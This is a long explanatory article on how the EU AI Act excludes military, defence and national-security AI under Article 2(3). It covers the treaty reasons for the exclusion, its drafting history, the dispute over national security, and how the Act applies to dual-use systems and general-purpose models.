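# Does the EU AI Act regulate military AI and autonomous weapons?

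## What does the AI Act say about military AI?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, does not regulate AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. This exclusion is in Article 2(3). The Act also does not ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Diplomats often call them lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and their popular name is "killer robots".

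### How the Act works

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. An EU regulation applies directly to governments, companies and individuals in every member state, whereas a directive requires each state to write its own law. The Act's numbered articles are binding. The 180 recitals before them guide interpretation but cannot override an article. The Act's purpose, set out in Article 1, is to improve the functioning of the internal market for AI while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act is structured much like the EU's product-safety laws.

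The Act places most duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, an explanatory page on the Act, gives the example of a tool that screens CVs. The tool's developer is the provider, and a bank that uses it to screen applicants is a deployer.

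The Act imposes stricter duties on riskier AI systems. Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices. Providers may sell high-risk systems only after a conformity assessment, a procedure to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws or a safety component of one (Annex I), or because its intended use is listed in Annex III. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to transparency duties, and most other AI systems face no new obligations. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models on which many different applications run.

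These rules take effect in stages. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law numbered Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The timetable is now as follows.

| From | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including the exclusion, and the original eight prohibitions |
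| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, apart from the later items below |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further prohibitions |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |

For an exclusively military system none of these deadlines matters, since the exclusion removes it from the whole regulation.

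### The three parts of Article 2(3)

Article 2(3) has three subparagraphs. The first does not mention armed forces. It excludes "areas outside the scope of Union law" from the Act and provides that the Act may not "in any event" affect the member states' competences, meaning their legal powers, in national security. This holds whatever type of body a state entrusts with national security tasks, so a private contractor that runs software for an intelligence service is in the same position as the service itself. The Act does not define where EU law ends, which depends on the EU treaties.

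The second subparagraph is the most important in practice. It says that the Act does not apply to an AI system in so far as somebody places it on the market, puts it into service or uses it "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Article 3 defines the first two of these activities. Placing on the market means making a system available on the EU market for the first time, and putting into service means supplying it for first use or for one's own use. The exclusion therefore covers a manufacturer that offers target-recognition software to European armies, a defence ministry that builds such software in its own laboratory, and the soldiers who operate it.

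The subparagraph also applies to use "with or without modification". If an army buys an ordinary commercial image-recognition program, its military use of the program stays outside the Act whether or not it adapts the program. The Act still applies to the program's civilian customers, because the words "in so far as" attach the exclusion to an activity, not to the software itself. The word "exclusively" causes the most trouble, because many systems also have a civilian purpose, and the Act does apply to their providers.

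The third subparagraph limits Article 2(1), which applies the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU if their AI system's output is used in the Union. Suppose an American company analyses satellite images on servers in the United States and sends the results to a European defence ministry. The company has not supplied its AI system in the EU, but under Article 2(1) alone the Act would apply because the output is used there. The third subparagraph exempts such systems if their output is used in the Union exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

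The type of organisation is irrelevant in all three subparagraphs, and the second and third depend on the purpose the AI serves. The exclusion therefore covers a private arms manufacturer as much as a general staff, but a defence ministry is not exempt simply because it is a defence ministry. Under recital 24, a military system falls under the Act if someone uses it for other purposes, such as humanitarian work or law enforcement. Article 3 does not define a military, defence or national-security purpose, so it is not obvious whether software that ranks applicants for a ministry's civilian office jobs has one.

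The second and third subparagraphs concern AI systems and do not mention general-purpose AI models, although two neighbouring paragraphs on research cover both. A company that releases a general-purpose model on the EU market therefore keeps its duties as a model provider even if armies are among its customers. It is less clear whether the first subparagraph would exempt a model supplied only to armed forces.

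All of this is current law. The 2026 amendment left the 2024 wording of Article 2(3) unchanged. Elsewhere in Article 2, it replaced paragraph 2, on products that fall under certain sectoral safety laws, and paragraph 7, on data protection. It also added paragraph 13, which allows the Commission to limit duties that duplicate other product legislation.

### Weapons in the lists of banned and high-risk uses

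Even without the exclusion, a reader who went through the Act's lists would find no ban on autonomous weapons. The eight original prohibitions in Article 5 concern:

- manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm;
- the exploitation of people's age, disability or social or economic situation;
- social scoring;
- predictions that a person will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits;
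- the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV;
- emotion recognition at work and in education;
- biometric categorisation that infers traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement, with exceptions.

In 2026 the European Union added two more prohibitions, one on AI that generates or manipulates intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on AI that generates or manipulates child sexual abuse material. There have been ten prohibitions since 2 December 2026, and none of them is about weapons.

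Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The amendment did not change the annex. It does not list weapons either. Annex II mentions them, but only because "illicit trafficking in weapons, munitions or explosives" is one of the crimes for which police may, under certain conditions, use live facial recognition to search for a suspect.

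Recital 24 comes closest to addressing autonomous weapons. It refers to AI "in the context of the use of lethal force" and calls public international law the more appropriate framework for it. Under the Act's rules on general-purpose models, providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks. According to the European Commission, these include the risk that a model could enable a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. This duty applies to the companies that market such models and does not govern what weapons a state may build.

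The Act's prohibitions do not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes, because the whole regulation excludes such use. For instance, the ban on manipulative AI does not cover a system that an army uses only for psychological operations against an enemy, though other law may well restrict such an operation.

### The Commission's restatement of June 2025

The European Commission, which proposed the Act and enforces parts of it, confirmed this reading in its *Defence Readiness Omnibus* communication of 17 June 2025 (COM(2025) 820). The communication accompanied a package of measures to speed up European arms production, and it describes AI as a lever for "defence superiority" that Europe urgently needs to strengthen. It notes that the AI Act does not regulate research before a product reaches the market, in defence or any other field, or the development and use of AI exclusively for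 military, defence or national-security purposes. A communication is a policy document and cannot change the law, and the authoritative interpretation comes from the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, but the Commission's summary stays close to the article on this point.

The European Commission also mentions regulatory sandboxes, which national governments may create. In its view, these could help companies to develop defence-related AI quickly and flexibly, even where the AI counts as high-risk. A regulatory sandbox is a controlled environment in which a company develops and tests a new system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with the authorities, before the system goes on the market. The 2026 amendment requires every member state to have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others.

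If a defence company's product is exclusively military, the Act imposes no duties on it and does not class it as "high-risk", so there is no compliance problem for a sandbox to solve. The remark makes most sense for systems that are useful to armed forces but will also have civilian or police customers, such as a drone-navigation system intended for both markets, though the communication does not state this. The Commission was offering help to developers of defence-related AI, and the passage adds no restriction on what they may build.

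### How the opposite belief can arise

The AI Act excludes military AI, but someone who knows it only in outline could reasonably conclude the opposite. The European Commission calls it "the world's first comprehensive law for AI", and recital 9 describes its rules as applying across sectors. "Comprehensive" is a fair description of its coverage of the civilian economy, but the word doesn't suggest that a whole field is left out. The Commission's page on the Act mentions the exclusion in one sentence at the end of a paragraph on scope. Further down, it lists AI systems that operate "robots, drones, or medical devices" as possible high-risk examples, and a reader could easily picture military drones. The Act, however, deals with unmanned aircraft through the EU's civil aviation rules.

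The same sentence is also less precise than the law, because it limits the exclusion to systems "exclusively designed for" military, defence or national-security purposes. On that wording, a commercial image-recognition program that an army buys off the shelf would remain under the Act, since it wasn't designed for war. Under Article 2(3), however, the exclusion depends on how a system is supplied and used, so the army's use of the program falls outside the Act.

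The practices prohibited by Article 5 are usually labelled "unacceptable risk". The article is a closed list of ten entries, with no general clause prohibiting an AI system merely because its risks are intolerable. Many people would rank a machine that kills without a human decision first among unacceptable risks, but Article 5 would prohibit it only if it fell under one of the ten entries.

*Did the EU just outlaw Skynet?*, a blog post from the software company Ibexa, explains the Act's four risk levels and eight original bans, and asks whether the bans cover Skynet, the military AI in the *Terminator* films. It correctly concludes that they do not, because Article 2 excludes military use. It adds that the Act does cover police use, so police in the EU probably cannot use killer robots like those in the films.

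The AI Act covers police use of AI, but none of the prohibitions in Article 5 concerns armed robots. The law-enforcement uses that Annex III lists as high-risk involve assessing people and evidence: predicting who might become a victim or reoffend, evaluating whether evidence is reliable, polygraphs, and profiling. An armed police robot might therefore count as high-risk because it recognises faces, for example, but not because it carries a gun. Limits on arming police robots have to come from other law, above all human-rights law and national rules on police use of force.

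The European Parliament's role also causes confusion. It adopted the AI Act jointly with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and it has separately called for a ban on autonomous weapons in non-binding political resolutions. Readers can easily confuse reports of those resolutions with reports that the Parliament has passed a law banning dangerous AI.

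## Why does the Act leave military and national-security AI out?

The Act leaves out military and national-security AI because the EU has little power over defence and national security, and its member states wanted to keep it that way. The EU treaties prevent the Union from legislating on how armed forces fight, but they did not require an exclusion as broad as the one in Article 2(3). Most of the extra breadth came from the member states' governments.

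### The treaty argument

The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it in two treaties, the Treaty on European Union (TEU) and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Every EU law therefore needs a legal basis, meaning a treaty article that authorises it. If no article authorises a law, the matter stays with the member states.

The AI Act's main legal basis is Article 114 TFEU, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. Some member states had started to explore their own AI rules, and in recital 3 the EU justifies the Act by the risk that diverging rules would fragment the market. Article 16 TFEU, on personal data, supports only a few rules on police use, such as those on remote biometric identification. The EU based the 2026 amendment on Article 114 alone.

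The treaty provisions on security, however, limit the EU's power to legislate. Under Article 4(2) TEU, the Union must respect the essential functions of the state, and national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Title V TEU covers foreign and security policy, including the common defence policy. National governments make the decisions in this field, usually unanimously, and Articles 24 and 31 TEU rule out legislative acts. The AI Act is a legislative act, so the EU could not have adopted it, or a military version of it, under Title V.

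The treaty argument for the exclusion is that the EU's internal-market power, Article 114, covers trade and not war, that the treaties' defence chapter does not permit legislation, and that national security is the responsibility of the member states. The claim about trade is the weak point, because Article 114 covers products, and targeting software, though used in war, is also a product that companies sell across borders.

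Harmonisation may also have mattered to governments because it limits the rules they can set themselves. Under recital 1, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. If the Act had covered military AI, a country might have needed such authorisation to ban its own companies from building autonomous weapons. Governments that wanted strict limits on weapons therefore had a reason to keep military AI out of the Act, as did governments that wanted no limits.

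### The reasons in recital 24

Recital 24 gives separate reasons for excluding military and national-security AI. For military and defence purposes, it cites Article 4(2) TEU and the special character of national and common EU defence policy. According to the recital, public international law is the better framework for military AI because it governs those policies. For national security, the recital cites the member states' sole responsibility under Article 4(2), the "specific nature and operational needs" of national security activities, and the national rules that already apply to them.

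Of the reasons given in Recital 24, only the references to the treaties concern what the EU is allowed to do. The others are about policy. If the EU had no power over military AI, it would not matter whether international law was the more appropriate framework. International rules also do not normally prevent EU law from applying. Civil aircraft, for example, have to comply with both an international convention and EU safety law. The recital suggests that lawmakers thought they had to exclude part of the field and preferred to exclude the rest.

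### How the exclusion grew

The drafting history supports that reading. During the negotiations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-society organisation based in The Hague, compared the early versions of the Act in its paper *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*. The table adds the later ones.

| Version | What it excluded |
| --- | --- |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes |
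| Slovenian presidency text, November 2021 | AI developed or used exclusively for military or national-security purposes |
| Council position, December 2022 | AI for military, defence or national-security activities, whoever carries them out |
| Final Act, 2024 | AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever carries out the activity |

The Commission's draft exclusion was narrow. Recital 12 justified it only where the military use fell "under the exclusive remit" of the common foreign and security policy. It is not clear that a national army's use of AI outside any EU mission would have qualified.

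Slovenia chaired the Council in the second half of 2021. Its compromise text added national security to the exclusion and introduced the sentence on lethal force and international law that is now in recital 24. A year later, the governments' joint position added defence, extended the exclusion to private entities and dropped the word "exclusively". The Parliament's position did not include a national-security exclusion. According to European Sources Online, the Parliament endorsed that position on 14 June 2023 and the two sides reached an informal agreement on 9 December. The agreement restored "exclusively" but otherwise kept most of what the governments wanted.

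Some of the additions settled doubts about what the Act covers. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law had asked whether it would cover a private company that developed military AI on its own initiative. Under the final wording it does not, if the company supplies the system only for excluded purposes. The organisation also asked about soldiers on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission who use remote biometric identification with emotion recognition. The word "defence" makes the exclusion more likely to cover them, but this is still uncertain because the Act does not define military or defence purposes.

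The Commission evidently thought in 2021 that it could propose the Act without an express exclusion for national security. This suggests that the exclusion's specific wording was a political demand. It does not prove that the exclusion was unnecessary, because Article 4(2) TEU limits EU law whether or not a regulation repeats it.

### How far EU law can reach into defence

EU law already governs parts of the defence sector. Directive 2009/81/EC regulates how public authorities award defence and security contracts, and Directive 2009/43/EC simplifies the transfer of defence products between member states. Both are based at least partly on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, which was then in Article 95 of the EC Treaty and is now in Article 114 TFEU. The transfer directive covers the products on the EU's Common Military List, and *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/290* (2025)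 updated it to match the list's 2024 edition. More recently, the provisional text negotiated for the European Defence Industry Programme, published in the European Parliament's *EDIP Regulation*, named Article 114 as one of several legal bases.

Precedents show that the EU can use its internal-market power for military goods, but they concern how states buy, move and produce arms, not which weapons an army may have or how it may use them. Article 346 TFEU lets a member state take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests connected with the production of or trade in arms. Even if the Act had covered weapons, governments could have invoked that article to avoid some of its rules.

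The Court of Justice has applied EU law to soldiers as well. In case C-742/19, a member of the Slovenian armed forces claimed overtime pay for stand-by periods during guard duty. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-742/19 / Judgment* (2021) records that Slovenia's supreme court asked whether EU law on working time applied to the armed forces, given Article 4(2) TEU. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2021) answered that it did, with exceptions. The Working Time Directive does not apply to guard duty that forms part of initial training, operational exercises or an actual military operation. It also does not apply to work so specific that the army cannot rotate staff to comply with the limits on hours.

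The Court thus based the limits of EU law on the type of activity and did not exempt the armed forces as a whole. If the same approach applied to AI, the EU could probably regulate software that a defence ministry uses to plan office shifts, but probably not software that a unit uses to select targets in combat. This is only an analogy, since the case was about workers' protection and the directive has its own exceptions. Still, it indicates that the treaties required an exclusion for military operations, and that excluding everything with a military or defence purpose was partly a choice.

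Countries outside the EU have made a similar choice. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined AI rules in the EU and in places such as Brazil, Japan, South Korea and Kenya. They left defence and national security out of their study, partly because AI laws often exclude those fields. They remarked that exclusions comparable to the EU's "recur across the sample", but they did not count them or compare their wording, so this is weak evidence of how common they are. Still, the EU treaties cannot explain an exclusion in Korean or Brazilian law. Governments seem to keep military AI out of general AI laws even when they could include it. Schwab and colleagues note that governments regulate military AI separately, often in unpublished documents.

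### The dispute over national security

The national-security part of the exclusion has drawn more legal criticism than the military part, because the Court of Justice of the European Union had recently ruled on the subject. In October 2020 it decided two sets of cases, *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, about national laws that required telecoms and internet companies to store communications data or pass it to security agencies. The Court rejected several governments' argument that such laws fell outside EU law because they served national security. According to the Court's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), EU law does not allow states to order general and indiscriminate retention or transmission of such data, even to safeguard national security, although exceptions are possible when a state faces a serious threat.

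The Court held in both judgments that Article 4(2) TEU does not exempt a national measure from EU law merely because its purpose is to protect national security. Under paragraphs 102 to 104 of *La Quadrature du Net*, when a state obliges companies to process data, EU law applies to what the companies have to do. When the state intercepts communications by its own means and imposes no duties on companies, the EU's rules on electronic privacy do not apply, and data protection is mainly a matter for national law.

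Paragraph 135 of the same judgment defines national security as a state's chief interest in protecting its core functions and the basic interests of its society. This includes preventing and punishing acts, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures. Ordinary crime therefore falls outside the Court's definition.

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that Article 2(3) conflicts with these judgments. The Court had limited the national-security exception to purely governmental activity, but the Act's exclusion also covers activity by private bodies. Vogiatzoglou argues that the Court's interpretation of the treaties overrides the Act because it ranks above a regulation. Vogiatzoglou also sees the exclusion as part of a pattern, since the governments had tried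 in 2021 to insert an almost identical clause into a proposed regulation on electronic privacy, which never became law.

The argument has a gap, because a limit on the EU's power to regulate does not oblige it to regulate everything within that limit. In 2020 the Court held that governments could not invoke national security to escape a directive that already applied to telecoms companies. It did not say that every later EU law must cover private companies that work for security agencies. Lawmakers often regulate less than they could. For example, the AI Act also excludes systems developed solely for scientific research, which does not imply that the EU has no power over them.

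The facts also differ, because the law compelled the telecoms companies to store or hand over data, whereas a company that sells an analysis tool to an intelligence service does so by choice. After the sale, the service may run the tool alone, which looks more like the purely governmental activity that the Court left to national law. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, an article in *European Papers*, notes that governments increasingly buy spyware and predictive tools from private firms, and calls the reach of EU law in this area "unclear and convoluted".

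Vogiatzoglou's objection is stronger against a government that reads Article 2(3) as a statement about EU law in general. If a state claimed that the AI Act's exclusion exempted its private security contractors from all EU law, the claim would contradict *La Quadrature du Net*, and no regulation can change the treaties. The exclusion is probably valid if it limits only the AI Act. The case law would then matter mostly for interpreting the exclusion, because the Court reads security exceptions narrowly and could apply its own definition of national security to decide which systems qualify.

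No case on Article 2(3) had reached the Court when Vogiatzoglou wrote in December 2024, and the Court does not appear to have ruled on the provision by December 2026. This is unsurprising because the duties for high-risk systems, which companies and authorities are most likely to dispute, do not yet apply.

### Objections from civil society and the governments' case

Civil-society groups focused their criticism on national security. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law published a paper endorsed by seven other organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now. In it, the Center accepted an exclusion for military operations under the EU's foreign and security policy but opposed a blanket exclusion for national security. It wanted any exemption to be strictly necessary and proportionate, and to respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

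Its main reason was that the Act does not tell states what security policy to pursue. The Act's requirements are basic and mostly ensure that a system is accurate, robust and secure and works as specified. A security service needs reliable software as much as a bank does, and its errors can deprive people of their liberty. The organisation also warned that a state could revive a banned practice, such as live facial recognition in public places, by declaring that it served national security. It cited Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, as an example of how such labels fail. Pegasus was nominally a national-security tool, but governments allegedly also used it for law enforcement, violating human rights on a large scale.

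The warning about banned practices describes the law correctly, since the exclusion extends to Article 5. The Pegasus example is less conclusive. It shows that a state may use a security tool for other purposes, but under recital 24 such use brings the system back within the Act. Such use is hard to detect, though, because the state using the tool also decides how much to disclose about it.

Governments base their case on responsibility and secrecy. National security is the only field that Article 4(2) TEU expressly reserves to the member states, and recital 24 notes that national rules for it already exist. If the high-risk duties applied, an intelligence service might also have to give a civilian market authority technical documents about tools whose existence it keeps secret. This disclosure problem is a serious objection to ordinary market supervision but a weaker one to the requirements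 themselves, because a state could have assigned the checks to a body with security clearance.

### Other law that still applies

Other laws can still apply to an AI system that the AI Act excludes. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, has its own exception for national security, but the Court's case law limits it. Vogiatzoglou argues, for instance, that EU data-protection law, and with it the Charter of Fundamental Rights, applies when an intelligence service analyses data that internet providers originally collected. The 2026 amendment kept a provision that the Act does not affect the main data-protection laws, apart from specific rules such as those on detecting bias.

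Human-rights treaties also apply. The European Convention on Human Rights binds all EU member states and has no general exclusion for national security, although it lets states restrict some rights on national-security grounds. If a security agency wrongly flags someone using an AI tool, that person can still bring a human-rights claim, first in the national courts and then in the European Court of Human Rights. Such a claim usually comes after the harm, whereas the AI Act's high-risk rules require checks before a system goes into use.

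## What happens when a system has both military and civilian uses?

If a system has both military and civilian uses, the AI Act normally applies to the civilian ones. The military exclusion depends on purpose, so a system is not exempt just because a defence company makes it or an army uses it. The same software can be covered by the Act for the company that sells it but excluded for one of its customers.

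### A test for mixed uses

The rules on mixed use are in the AI Act's *Recital 24*. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain them in paragraphs 22 to 28 of the February 2025 text. They come down to two questions:

1. **For what purposes does the provider supply the system?** If they are all military, defence or national-security purposes, the provider has no duties under the Act. If there is any other purpose, such as policing, the provider must make the system comply.
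2. **What is this particular user doing with it?** Military, defence and national-security uses are outside the Act, even if the provider had to comply. Any other use is inside, even if it is temporary and the system was built for war.

The Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices are not binding. They have been available in all official EU languages since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a summary of the July version, still describes the exclusion as covering systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which suggests that the Commission did not change its position.

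The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) added more detail in May 2026. The compliance company Secure Privacy (2026) reported that the consultation on the draft closed on 23 July and that the final version was due by the end of the year. The draft is not binding either, and its examples may still change.

### One product in four situations

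Imagine a company whose software finds people in video from a drone. An optional function compares their faces with a database.

| Situation | The company | The users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It sells the software only to an army | Outside the Act | The army is outside |
| It sells the software to an army and to border police | Inside, and must make the software comply | The army is outside, the border police are inside |
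| An army lends its military version to a civilian service for a flood search | Outside, if it supplied that version only for military purposes | The rescue service is inside and must ensure compliance |
| An army buys the company's civilian product | Inside for its civilian sales | The army is outside, civilian customers are inside |

A company that sells a system only to an army has no duties under the Act for that system, but labelling it "military only" is not enough to qualify for the exclusion. In the general part of the May 2026 draft, the European Commission says that a system's intended purpose depends on its instructions, contracts, sales material and technical documents taken together. A line in the terms of service that rules out high-risk uses does not help a provider whose marketing promotes them. The Commission wrote this about high-risk uses, not about the military exclusion,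 but an authority would probably take the same view of software that a company labels "military only" and then advertises to police forces.

If the company sells the drone software to both an army and border police, it must comply with the Act, and its duties depend on the risk category. Annex III lists systems that detect, recognise or identify people for border control. The European Commission's draft includes unmanned platforms that flag human presence so that a patrol can respond. The drone software would therefore be high-risk even if the face comparison were switched off and a human officer checked every alert.

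The draft also describes a drone that helps police assess a crime scene by detecting armed people, weapons or other hazards. This use alone does not make the system high-risk, because it assesses a place and not the risk to a particular person. If the drone also identified people by their faces, it could be high-risk as a biometric system. If police used that function live in a public place, the prohibition on real-time identification would apply unless the use fell under one of its exceptions.

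A rescue service that borrows military software for a flood search must verify that the software complies before using it. What it must verify depends on the software's function. According to the draft, software that searches drone images for missing people without using biometric data is not a high-risk identification system, and search and rescue is not border control. A tool that only shows a commander where the casualties are is also exempt from the high-risk rules. A tool intended to decide where to send rescuers is high-risk, and one that compares faces with a missing-persons database very likely is too. The Act would therefore cover a simple flood search but impose few specific requirements on it.

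A high-risk use would be much harder for the rescue service. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It is unclear whether this article covers a system that was outside the Act when its maker supplied it, but recital 24 also makes the new user responsible. The service could hardly meet those duties without the manufacturer's help, since they include documenting how the system works and what data went into it. If soldiers flew the drone to help flood victims, the army would probably be in the same position as the rescue service, because humanitarian work is not an excluded purpose.

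When an army uses a civilian AI product, that use falls outside the Act, but the company that sells the product keeps its duties towards civilian customers. If the company also starts to advertise the product to armies, it remains a provider under the Act because the product still has a civilian purpose.

### Why police are covered and intelligence services are not

The European Commission gives a similar example in its 2025 guidelines. A company offers a remote biometric identification system for both law enforcement and national security. Such a system identifies people at a distance without their active involvement. The Commission calls it "dual use", a term that has a different meaning in export-control law. The company must make the system comply with the Act. But if an intelligence agency, or a private operator working for it, uses real-time identification in a public square to gather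 intelligence, that use is outside the Act. A police force that used the same product there to find a suspect would have to respect the Act's prohibition on real-time identification and its exceptions.

The 2026 draft applies the same approach to the high-risk rules. If a provider intends a system for both police and intelligence services, and the use is on the law-enforcement list, the European Commission treats the system as high-risk but places no deployer duties on the intelligence services. The same is true if the two authorities develop a system together and the police will also use it. The Act does not apply if only intelligence services will use the system, and only outside law enforcement.

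Whether a use counts as law enforcement or national security depends on the work, not on which authority does it. The Act defines law enforcement as preventing, investigating, detecting or prosecuting crimes and carrying out sentences, which includes protecting against threats to public security. National security is narrower. The Commission, citing the Court of Justice, says it does not include road safety or the administration of justice. If an intelligence service investigates crimes, as some national laws allow, the high-risk rules can apply to that part of its work.

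According to paragraph 28 of the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the Act covers Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency. The Commission gives no reason there, but it is probably that both are EU bodies with powers under EU law, so they cannot claim a responsibility that the treaties reserve to the member states. The 2026 draft is slightly narrower on Frontex, applying the law-enforcement list to it only where its activities are law enforcement. The separate list for border control also names EU agencies.

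Terrorism shows how hard it can be to separate national security from policing. Police investigate it as a crime, but the Court also uses it as an example of a threat to national security. In the Verfassungsblog article on the exclusion, Vogiatzoglou explains that the Court distinguishes national from public security by how serious and specific a threat is. Public security concerns a more general and permanent risk of disturbances or serious crime. Vogiatzoglou objects that nobody can apply this distinction in advance, when a system goes on the market. That is true, but a supplier that sells to the police must comply anyway. The uncertainty mainly affects users, especially services that do both police and national security work.

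### The missing word "exclusively"

The first sentence of recital 24 excludes AI systems "if, and insofar as" they serve military, defence or national-security purposes, without the word "exclusively" that appears in Article 2(3). A company that sells the same system to an army and to border police might therefore argue that only the copies sold to the border police have to comply with the Act.

This argument is weak, because the article takes precedence over the recital, and a later sentence of the recital places systems with both kinds of purpose under the Act and makes their providers responsible for compliance. The Commission also treats exclusivity as a condition of the exemption. Judging by the drafting history, the recital's first sentence is probably left over from the governments' 2022 text, which had dropped "exclusively" before the final negotiations put it back into the article.

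The wording is harder to apply when one user has two purposes at once. Suppose a navy uses the drone software on a single patrol both to watch for hostile boats and to alert border guards to migrants. The Act covers the alerts, because the 2026 draft includes systems that track people at sea for border control, even on the high seas. The watch for hostile boats is probably still outside the Act, though this is less certain because the patrol as a whole is not exclusively military. The exclusion in Article 2(3) applies "in so far as" a use is military, and under recital 24 the Act's coverage of a system should not affect the armed forces' ability to use it for defence.

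### General-purpose models in military use

The exclusion mentions AI systems but not the general-purpose models underlying them. This leaves unclear what obligations a model's supplier has when armed forces use the model. There seems to be little legal commentary on this, so what follows is mostly inference from the Act's text.

A company that sells a model generally keeps its duties under the Act even if an army also uses it. Article 53 requires the company to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also manage systemic risks. These duties do not require the company to control how the army uses the model, and the Act does not cover a system that the army builds on the model for military purposes.

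If an arms manufacturer builds the general-purpose AI model into a targeting system, the Act still covers the model but not the targeting system. The model's supplier may then have to give the manufacturer the same technical information as any other company that builds on the model, because Article 53 makes no exception for military customers. The Act imposes no duties on the manufacturer for the targeting system.

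The hardest case is a model that a company develops only for armed forces. The neighbouring exclusions for research cover models as well as systems, so a court could conclude that lawmakers left models out of the military exclusion on purpose. However, the omission may be an oversight, because the governments had settled most of that exclusion's wording by December 2022, before negotiators agreed on the chapter on general-purpose models. It would also be odd to exclude a weapon's software but regulate the model inside it when neither has a civilian use. A supplier of such a model would probably rely on the first subparagraph of Article 2(3), which protects the member states' powers over national security.

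A supplier's own terms may restrict military use more than the Act does. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, mentions that the American company Anthropic resisted Pentagon pressure to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The AI Act did not require those safeguards.

### The dispute over military AI in civilian life

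Besliu, a journalist, also asked researchers and campaigners what happens when military systems move into civilian use. Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University replied that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. He is right that the articles have no special rule for them, but recital 24 does address them, and the dispute is about whether its rule works.

Aljosa Ajanovic of the European Digital Rights network argues that checking a system when it enters civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data, trained the model or chose their assumptions. He adds that military systems are designed to treat people as potential threats, and that they keep this design in civilian use. He also sees constant demand for such transfers, for example when authorities use counterterrorism surveillance tools to monitor street protests.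 He therefore favors prohibitions and safeguards that apply earlier, to military and national-security AI itself.

Frank Slijper of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, is concerned that systems trained on military data may fail civilian standards, because the data may be classified, collected without consent or skewed towards the conditions of an operation. He gives facial recognition as an example of the wider danger. Israeli military intelligence has used software from Corsight to help identify potential targets, and Corsight says the software works when less than half of a face is visible. Critics fear that such systems will also make errors when they are used in civilian settings.

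Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, replies that military AI is governed by defence procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Gambula adds that even brief civilian use brings a system under the Act. Slijper answers that military systems keep changing, so someone would have to monitor them continuously.

Gambula is right that armies test what they buy, but they test whether a system works for a military mission. A system can pass even if its data would be unlawful or unrepresentative in a civilian setting. Ajanovic's objection is strongest where the rescue service or police force has no access to the development records. Legally, a system may not be put to a high-risk use unless someone can show that it complies, but an authority can enforce this only if it finds out about the use. The Act does not require a check of the training data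 for uses that are not high-risk, such as the simple flood search, so an earlier check under the same rules would not help in those cases.

The timetable also weakens the safeguard for now. The high-risk duties have been postponed, and the European Commission notes in the 2026 draft that a transitional rule covers older systems. Providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

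Besliu points to two projects funded by the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development. The German company Hensoldt takes part in the €18 million FaRADAI project, which develops AI that can adapt in military settings where data is scarce. The Spanish company Indra leads the €13.5 million EU-GUARDIAN project, which automates the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. Both companies also work on products with military and civilian uses. Indra aims its IndraMind system at defence operations and civil infrastructure, while Hensoldt makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft. Hensoldt says nobody has deployed these computers or sensors for civilian purposes.

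The two projects show how a transfer could happen, but Besliu does not report that one has. Neither company explained what controls stop data and tools from moving between its military and civilian work. No EU institution has the authority to follow a funded system after its project ends, and a Commission spokesperson said the fund's role stops at research and development. This gap in oversight matters most when someone borrows a finished military system for civilian use. If Indra used know-how from EU-GUARDIAN in a new civilian product, that product would still have to meet the Act's requirements like any other.

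### How civilian rules affect military suppliers

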